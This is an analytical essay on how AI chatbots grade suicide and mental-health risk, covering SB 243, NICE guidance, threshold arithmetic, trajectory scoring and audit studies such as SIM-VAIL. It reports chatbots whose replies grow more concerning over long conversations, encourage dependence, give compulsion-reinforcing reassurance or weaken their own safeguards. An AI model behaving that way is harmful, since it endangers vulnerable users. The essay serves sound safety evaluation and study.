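The law may leave the developer little choice about the banner. The California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), also known as SB 243, requires operators to refer suicidal users to a crisis service regardless of severity, so an operator can't withhold the referral because of a low grade.

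The law also doesn't settle whether operators must grade severity. It doesn't define "evidence-based" or "measuring", and it doesn't mention severity levels. Krishnan and colleagues' reading is reasonable, but an operator with a well-tested yes-or-no classifier could argue that it complies too.

From July 2027, operators must report each year how many referrals they issued and describe their protocols. According to a California State Assembly analysis, an earlier version of the bill would have required them to report how often they detected suicidal ideation and to undergo independent audits. The final law dropped both requirements. An operator would therefore report the same number of referrals whether it showed its banners to people in crisis or to novelists writing about suicide.

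The law also makes missed cases expensive for operators. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation, but there is no similar penalty for an unnecessary referral. This encourages operators to lower their thresholds, which does little harm as long as the response is a banner. However, detection also intrudes on users' privacy, even when no banner appears. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* warns that operators may have to analyse and keep sensitive information about users' mental health.

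### The case against risk levels

Many clinicians who work with suicidal patients think that sorting people by risk does more harm than good. *Self-harm* (2024), a guideline from England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), tells health and care staff not to use risk scales, or categories such as low, medium and high, to predict suicide or repeated self-harm, or to decide who receives treatment.

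The main reason is that suicide is very hard to predict. *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025) combined 53 studies covering 35 million records. The algorithms had a specificity of 91–95% but a sensitivity of only 45–82%, and 6–17% of the people they classed as high-risk went on to die by suicide or need hospital treatment for self-harm. For suicide in the general population, the researchers estimate that even a fairly good algorithm would be right about only one in 1,000 of the people it flagged. They conclude that the algorithms are no better than older risk scales and too inaccurate for deciding who gets treatment.

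A low rating can also be dangerous. According to NHS England's *Staying safe from suicide*, four in five people who die by suicide while in contact with mental health services had a rating of low or no risk at their last assessment. The ratings may still be informative. Suppose clinicians rate 95% of patients as low or no risk, and 80% of deaths occur among them. The other 5% of patients account for 20% of deaths, so their death rate is nearly five times that of the lower-rated group. But a service that helped only the higher-rated 5% would miss most of the people who die.

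NICE's advice rests on less direct evidence than its firm wording suggests. NICE's *Evidence review for risk assessment and formulation* (2022) found no studies that compared using risk assessment with not using it. It relied on two studies comparing how well different kinds of staff assessed risk, and on the committee's own experience. The committee worried mainly that services deny care to people rated low risk and that a rating makes a changeable risk look fixed.

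Seyedsalehi and Fazel think the critics go too far. (Fazel helped develop OxSATS.) They argue that a prediction can be useful even if it is usually wrong, as long as the response is cheap and harmless. They cite a study of American primary care in which safety planning with follow-up phone calls would be cost-effective if at least 0.8% of flagged patients went on to attempt suicide. For cognitive behavioural therapy, which costs more, the threshold was 1.7%.

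A low threshold can flag many people, however. *Risk of death by suicide following self-harm presentations to healthcare*, the original study of OxSATS, used a cutoff of 1%, which makes sense if a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm. At that cutoff, OxSATS flagged 82% of the patients who died by suicide within a year and 46% of those who didn't. That false-alarm rate might be acceptable if a flag leads to a phone call, but not if it leads to a hospital admission. Seyedsalehi and Fazel also say they know of no study that has tested whether using any suicide prediction model improves patients' lives.

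### Can levels describe need without predicting death?

A designer could reply that a chatbot's severity levels are meant to describe what a user is saying now, so that the system can offer suitable help, and not to predict who will die. Someone who says they plan to kill themselves tonight needs more urgent support than someone who sometimes wishes not to wake up, even if neither goes on to attempt suicide.

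The British guidance supports part of this reply. NICE tells staff to establish how distressed a person is and whether there is any immediate concern about their safety. It also prioritises referral for people whose distress is high or whose suicidal intent is increasing. NHS England wants practitioners to tell colleagues how concerned they are and over what period, as in "I'm very concerned about their safety today". Both therefore expect staff to distinguish degrees of urgency, even though they reject fixed risk categories.

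But calling a level "present need" doesn't by itself answer the critics' objections. If a system shows the helpline only to users at level 2 or above, it withholds help from people at lower levels, which is what NICE fears. A better design makes the helpline easy for everyone to find and uses the levels only to add support. The level also has to expire or change quickly, because a low level is no evidence that someone will be safe later that day. NHS England notes that suicidal impulses can shift within minutes, and that many people who act on them had no plan shortly before.

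The reply works less well for the most intrusive responses. A banner can be useful whatever happens next, but alerting a relative makes sense mainly because something terrible might happen soon. That is a prediction about the next few hours, even if the company never calls it one. Most of the studies that Spittal and colleagues reviewed cover months or years, so they don't show how well a reviewer can make such a short-term prediction, and there is little reason to assume that it is easy.

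Clinicians can avoid some of these problems by offering every patient a full assessment, as Spittal and colleagues recommend for people who come to hospital after self-harm. A chatbot company can similarly show every user a helpline link, because that costs almost nothing, but it can't have a person review 800 million users' conversations every week. It has to choose which conversations to review, and ranking users by their current messages seems better than choosing at random. This is a reason to use levels when a response is scarce, but it doesn't show that levels work well.

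Researchers could test directly whether grading responses by severity helps users. They could randomly assign users who express suicidal thoughts to receive either the same full set of support options or options that depend on severity, with the helpline available to both groups. A day later, they could ask users whether the response suited their needs and how distressed they felt. If the graded responses did no better, the developer could drop the levels and give everyone the same options.

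### When help does harm

Responses more forceful than a banner can do serious harm. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026), a primer for the nonprofit Partnership on AI, describes concerns about helplines that send the police when a risk seems imminent. Sending the police can endanger people from minority groups who face a higher risk of police violence. Some people avoid helplines because they fear being hospitalized against their will.

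Fear of the response can also make later risk harder to detect. NHS England notes that fear of hospital often stops people from revealing suicidal feelings. If a user's relative receives an unnecessary alert, the user may likewise stop telling the chatbot how they feel, so the classifier may miss a real crisis.

Such effects count toward the harm of a false alarm. Suppose they raise that harm from 1 unit to 3, while a miss still does 4 units of harm. The threshold then rises from 20% to 3/7, or 43%. Even a correct alert can do harm, for instance if the relative reacts angrily. If this halves the expected benefit of a correct alert, a miss does only 2 units of harm. With the harm of a false alarm at its original 1 unit, the threshold rises from 20% to 33%.

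Saltz and Leibowicz suggest that a chatbot may be abandoning someone in crisis when it ends the conversation. A system that responds to a high score by refusing to talk could therefore correctly flag someone at risk and still make things worse for them.

### Who decides what a mistake costs

Deciding whether a miss is four times or 40 times as bad as a false alarm requires a value judgement, which no amount of data about the classifier can replace. The people who make that judgement may not bear the consequences. A company faces lawsuits and bad publicity if it misses a suicidal user, but an unnecessary alert mostly harms the user. A company that considers only the harm to itself will probably set the threshold too low.

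According to Saltz and Leibowicz, the industry also hasn't agreed on when a chatbot should involve other services or people. Two companies with equally accurate classifiers could therefore respond very differently to the same message, and users would have no way of knowing why.

Users can make some of these decisions themselves. Trusted Contact already lets them choose whether to have a contact. It could also let them choose whether that person is alerted at the first serious sign or only when danger seems immediate. A default would still be necessary, and people who have been suicidal should help set it, along with clinicians and relatives.

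Clinicians and users may not agree, but the formula shows how much their disagreement matters. If clinicians think a missed alert is four times as bad as a false one, and users think it is only twice as bad, their thresholds are 20% and 33%. The two groups would then disagree only about people who score between those thresholds. A developer can count those people, and have clinicians and users review some of their conversations together before choosing a threshold.

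## Following risk through a conversation

A threshold on single messages can catch a user who states a suicide plan, but it can miss harm that builds up over a conversation. For example, a user might tell a chatbot about a business idea, then mention over the next few messages that they have hardly slept, that they feel better than they have in years, that their sister is being negative about the idea, and that they might put their savings into it. Any one of these could come from a healthy person having an exciting week, but together they look like the start of a manic episode.

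### Level, slope and peak

A yes/no classifier might record "no" for every one of those messages. A graded score can show that they are getting more worrying. Here are three invented conversations of eight messages, scored from 0 (no sign of harm) to 10 (an emergency), in a system that acts at 7:

| Conversation | Scores | Average | Slope | Peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3.0 | 0 | 3 |
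| Rising | 1, 1, 2, 3, 3, 4, 5, 5 | 3.0 | 0.64 | 5 |
| One disclosure | 2, 2, 2, 9, 2, 2, 2, 3 | 3.0 | 0 | 9 |

The slope is how much the best-fitting straight line through the scores rises per message. The rising conversation could be the one about the business. None of its messages scores as high as 7, but at this rate the line will cross 7 within three more messages. A rule that acts on any slope above 0.5 over eight messages would catch it now.

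In the last conversation, the user says in the fourth message that they have chosen a day to die, then goes back to asking about homework. The average and slope are the same as in the steady conversation, so only the peak reveals the disclosure.

The peak score is prone to false alarms in long conversations, because every message is another chance for one. If a classifier wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages, and its errors are independent, it will flag about 63% of harmless conversations with 100 messages (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰).

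The slope has the opposite problem and is unreliable in short conversations. If each score has a random error of about one point, the slope over eight messages has a typical error of 0.15, so a rise of 0.64 per message is probably real. Over four messages the typical error is 0.45, and the same rise could easily be noise. A slope, like an average, also assumes that the steps between scores are equal. For ordered levels, which may not be evenly spaced, a developer could instead compare the median level of recent messages with that of earlier ones.

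### What SIM-VAIL measures

SIM-VAIL, the framework in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (Nature Medicine, August 2026), tracks graded scores through whole conversations. A language model plays a user with one of five vulnerabilities (depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder or insecure attachment) and one of six aims, such as getting approval for a risky action. It played each of the 30 resulting profiles three times with each of nine chatbots, producing 810 conversations.

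Each conversation ended after ten turns (each a message and its reply), or earlier if the simulated user judged that the chatbot had failed. Another model then scored the turns and the whole conversations from 1 to 10 on 13 dimensions, producing over 90,000 ratings.

*A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* uses 13 dimensions, all of which describe the chatbot's conduct, not the user's condition. In its scoring guide, a 10 for dependence means that the chatbot encourages the user to rely on it exclusively, whether or not the user has become dependent. The simulated user's vulnerability is set by a written instruction, and the study doesn't measure whether that vulnerability worsens. If a user went into crisis while the chatbot responded perfectly, the score for concerning behaviour would stay at 1.

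### How the chatbots behaved

The chatbots' behaviour became more concerning as conversations went on, most quickly with simulated users who had mania or psychosis. These users also drew the most concerning behaviour overall, and users with obsessive-compulsive disorder drew the least. Simulated users with the same six aims but no vulnerability got better replies.

Newer models generally did better than older ones from the same company, except for xAI's Grok. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest average score for concerning behaviour, 1.02, followed by GPT-5 with 3.02. Because Anthropic's models had played the users and done the scoring, the researchers repeated the test of Claude with GPT-5 in both roles. Claude's average rose to 1.9, still lower than any other chatbot's in the main test. All nine chatbots date from 2025 or earlier, and their makers have since released newer ones.

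The researchers think the risk grows through a "vulnerability-amplifying interaction loop". For example, someone with obsessive-compulsive disorder asks whether a door handle could make them ill, and the chatbot says it couldn't. The relief lasts a few minutes, so they ask again. Each answer is kind and probably accurate, but together the answers keep the compulsion going.

A reviewer objected that rising scores don't prove that such a loop exists, since a chatbot might escalate regardless of what the user said. The researchers responded by adding an experiment, described in the study's *Peer Review File*. They took conversations in which a chatbot reply had scored at least 7 for concerning behaviour, replaced the first such reply with a safer one and let the conversation continue. Over the next five turns, the chatbot's scores were 0.4 to 0.7 points lower than in the original conversations.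 Making the user's preceding message calmer also improved the chatbot's reply.

So what each side says affects what follows, although a drop of 0.7 on a ten-point scale is modest. The experiment also doesn't show that a system should act on the slope of the scores, because the researchers intervened only after a reply's score had reached 7.

In *Vulnerability-Amplifying Interaction Loops*, an earlier version of the study, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) sorted the conversations into four patterns of risk: it stayed low, rose gradually, rose early and stayed high, or rose and then fell. The slope of the risk scores is good for detecting gradual rises. After an early rise, the scores are nearly flat, so their level is a better guide. When risk has risen and then fallen, the latest score is low, and only the peak score shows that the risk was once high.

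Many conversations ended early, so the researchers had filled in the missing turns by repeating the last score. When they instead continued those conversations to ten turns, 83.5% kept the same shape.

### One score or thirteen?

Weilnhammer and colleagues also examined how the 13 dimensions relate to one another. They used principal component analysis, which combines the dimensions into a few scores that account for most of the differences between conversations. The first score accounted for 62.4% of the variation and ran from good therapeutic quality to generally concerning behaviour. The second accounted for 8.5%, with dependence, avoidance and excessive reassurance at one end and harm to others and stigma at the other.

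A single score would therefore rank conversations fairly well but would not show what had gone wrong. Conversations with manic or psychotic users tended towards harm to others and stigma, while the rest tended towards dependence and reassurance. A developer would need different fixes for these two sets of problems.

The 62.4% may exaggerate how closely the harms are related. The same model scored all 13 dimensions, so a bad general impression could have worsened its ratings on every one. Two of the dimensions, concerning behaviour and therapeutic quality, are also overall judgements, so their ratings would be expected to follow the others.

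Weilnhammer and colleagues suggest that reducing one kind of harm could make another worse. This is possible, but their analysis is weak evidence for it. The method requires the second combined score to be uncorrelated with the first, so when nearly all the harms rise and fall together, the second score has to weight some harms positively and others negatively. To test for a real trade-off, researchers would have to train a chatbot to be less reassuring, for example, and see whether it became more stigmatising.

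### Do clinicians agree with the scores?

For the validation, 27 doctors gave 488 ratings of how concerning single replies were. Their ratings correlated at .49 with the model's, compared with .41 between two doctors rating the same reply. The researchers conclude that the model is at least as reliable as an independent clinician.

The doctors' ratings are so noisy that even a perfect model would correlate at only about √.41, or .64, with any one doctor's ratings. The model's correlation of .49 is about three quarters of that maximum.

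The larger problem is that the doctors saw only one message and one reply, so they could not check whether the model detects harm that builds up over a conversation. The model also scored each turn without seeing the earlier ones. This prevents a bad start from affecting later scores, but a reply that is harmful only in context can pass. For example, the cheerful checklist for rehoming a dog would probably score well, even though the person receiving it may be preparing to die.

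The model did score whole conversations separately. A psychiatrist also scored a third of them, and his scores agreed fairly well with the model's (.73, where 1 is perfect). But he was the study's lead author and had helped choose the dimensions. A stronger test would have outside clinicians read whole conversations and mark where they first became worried.

### Stages instead of scores

*Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025) divides a user's decline into clinical stages. It starts from 18 reported cases in which a chatbot had contributed to serious harm, three each for addiction, anorexia, depression, homicide, psychosis and suicide. GPT-5 wrote five versions of each case for each of 24 combinations of age, gender and income, which made 2,160 scenarios.

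Each scenario followed a published staging model. The suicide model has three steps: pain and hopelessness produce a wish to die, the wish grows when the pain outweighs the person's connection to others, and finally the person becomes able to make an attempt. The models for addiction, anorexia, depression and psychosis have four stages, and the one for homicide has five. GPT-5 wrote three to five user messages per stage in advance. Four chatbots answered them, and GPT-5 mini judged whether each reply made further harm more likely, less likely or neither.

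GPT-5's replies were helpful 76.4% of the time at stage 1 and 93.0% at stage 4. Across all four chatbots, leaving out neutral replies, the helpful share rose from 52.1% to 65.4%. In SIM-VAIL, by contrast, chatbots got worse as conversations went on. Neither study isolates the effect of conversation length, and the design of the simulated users probably explains much of the difference. In the first study, scripted users stated their problems more openly at each stage and never reacted to a reply, whereas SIM-VAIL's users adapted their messages to make the chatbot fail.

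Archiwaranguprok and colleagues also report that three of the four chatbots did much worse at stage 5. They see this as a failure to cope with the most extreme cases, but most of the overall drop could reflect the absence of easier topics. Only the homicide scenarios have a fifth stage, and the chatbots handled homicide badly throughout. Of the replies that weren't neutral, 49.3% were helpful at stage 5, compared with 45.3% across all stages of the homicide scenarios. One of the three chatbots, Sao10K's Euryale, did get worse within homicide.

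Stages can preserve history that a severity score loses. In the staging model for depression, stage 2 is a major episode and stage 3 is the period afterwards, when some symptoms remain and the person could relapse. Someone at stage 3 may feel far better than they did at stage 2, and their severity score would correctly fall. But that score would not distinguish them from someone who has only ever been mildly unhappy.

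Scores show how someone is today better than stages do, including changes within a stage. They can also fall as easily as they rise. Real people recover, relapse and skip stages, while the scripts in this study only moved forwards. The stages are also unevenly spaced. In the psychosis model, the risk of developing the full disorder is 6%, 11%, 28% and 49% at the four stages.

A chatbot will often have too little information about a user's past to assign a stage. It could still score the current message and separately note any past episode the user mentions, much as a designer might record past suicide attempts separately from current suicidal thoughts.

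### When the safeguards weaken

The score for a chatbot's replies can rise even if the user isn't getting worse. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) acknowledges that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of its safety training may degrade in long ones. ChatGPT might correctly suggest a hotline when a user first mentions suicidal intent, but many messages later give an answer that breaks its own rules. OpenAI also said that when its systems failed to block harmful content, it was usually because a classifier underestimated the severity.

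*It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* (Morrin, Au Yeung and colleagues, 2026) describes a test OpenAI published in October 2025, which used suicide and self-harm conversations up to 40 turns long. The August version of GPT-5 gave fewer desirable replies as conversations grew longer, while the October version was more stable.

A separate classifier can avoid part of this problem by reading only the last few messages, which keeps its input short. But its latest score would not reflect a disclosure from an hour earlier. Storing the highest score so far alongside the latest one would solve this with little overhead.

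### Predicting the next message

Predicting risk from a slope means assuming that the recent trend will continue, but the messages may contain clues that it won't. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Protective Factor-Aware Dynamic Influence Learning for Suicide Risk Prediction on Social Media*, trained a model to predict the risk level of a user's next post, on a scale from Indicator to Attempt. They used 2,515 posts by 237 people on a Reddit forum about suicide. Annotators marked 19 risk factors, such as hopelessness, and five protective ones: social support, coping strategies, psychological capital (inner resources), a sense of responsibility, and meaning in life.

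In one example, a user mentions a way of killing themselves but adds that everyone has told them to seek emergency care, and their next post is at a lower risk level. Across the dataset, coping strategies clearly distinguished people whose next post was low-risk from those whose next was high-risk. Social support did so less clearly, perhaps because everyone on the forum was already receiving some. The researchers report that their model beat earlier models and general language models on three datasets.

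The method can only learn from people who post again. Someone who dies won't post again, and neither will someone who recovers and loses interest in the forum. The researchers also chose people who had written at least seven posts within a week, so the results may not apply to those who rarely post.

A chatbot could still use protective factors to choose a response, for example by encouraging someone to call the friend they mentioned. But a developer shouldn't subtract them from the severity score, because having a loving family doesn't mean a user has given up a suicide plan for tonight.

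### What a trend can miss

Simulated conversations are a limited guide to how real ones develop. The University of Oxford cautions in its summary of SIM-VAIL that the results don't show how often concerning behaviour occurs in ordinary use, because the simulated users were trying to provoke it. Doctors rated 80% of the simulated messages as plausible or genuine, but a series of plausible messages can still make an unrealistic conversation. Ten turns is also very short. Morrin and colleagues describe a 16-year-old who died by suicide after months of conversation with ChatGPT, including over 3,000 messages about his mental health and suicidal thoughts.

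Real conversations would not settle everything either, because people in very different mental states can write similar things. Morrin and colleagues point out that the patients at highest risk sometimes say the least. A flat line may mean that a user is well, or that they have stopped confiding in the chatbot. The researchers suggest asking people after a conversation how certain they feel of their beliefs and how strongly they want to continue, and later checking on their sleep and behaviour.

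Scores can also change because a different model is doing the scoring. In SIM-VAIL's checks, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 ranked conversations very similarly, with a correlation of .91, but GPT-5.2 generally gave higher scores for concerning behaviour. If a company switched from one model to the other halfway through a month, the scores would shift even if the conversations had not changed. The company should run both models on the same conversations and adjust the new scores before combining the two sets.

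Sudden changes are the most dangerous ones for a trend to miss. Network models of symptoms suggest that gradual pressure can tip someone into a crisis abruptly, and Li and colleagues note that the period of greatest danger often lasts only minutes or hours. Suppose a system smooths out noise by adding 80% of its old running score to 20% of the latest message's score. If a user with a running score of 2 suddenly starts sending messages that score 9, the first message raises the running score only to 3.4, and it takes six messages to pass 7. A system that uses a trend should therefore also check every message on its own and act immediately on a grave one.

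### The privacy cost of a running score

A score that lasts for one conversation adds little to what the company already holds, but tracking someone's risk for weeks requires the company to keep a record of that person's mental health. Anyone who obtained the record, for example through a data breach or a court order, would learn something the user may have told nobody else. The record could also be wrong. For example, a novelist's research might leave a high score that affected how the chatbot treated them for months.

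But without a record of a user's suicide attempt last month, a system can't recognize why their plan to rehome their dog is so worrying. OpenAI said in 2025 that it was researching ways for ChatGPT to respond appropriately when someone expresses suicidal intent in one chat and later starts another. It also said it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. Such limits on how information about risk is used would be more important if a system kept a lasting score.

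For research that links chatbot transcripts to health records, Morrin and colleagues recommend informed consent, collecting as little data as possible, storing identities separately and restricting access. A company could apply the same principles to a running score by storing a level and a date instead of the messages, deleting that record after a few weeks and letting users see or erase it. It could ask permission before carrying a score from one conversation to the next. Users who declined would still have the checks within each conversation, which don't require a lasting record.
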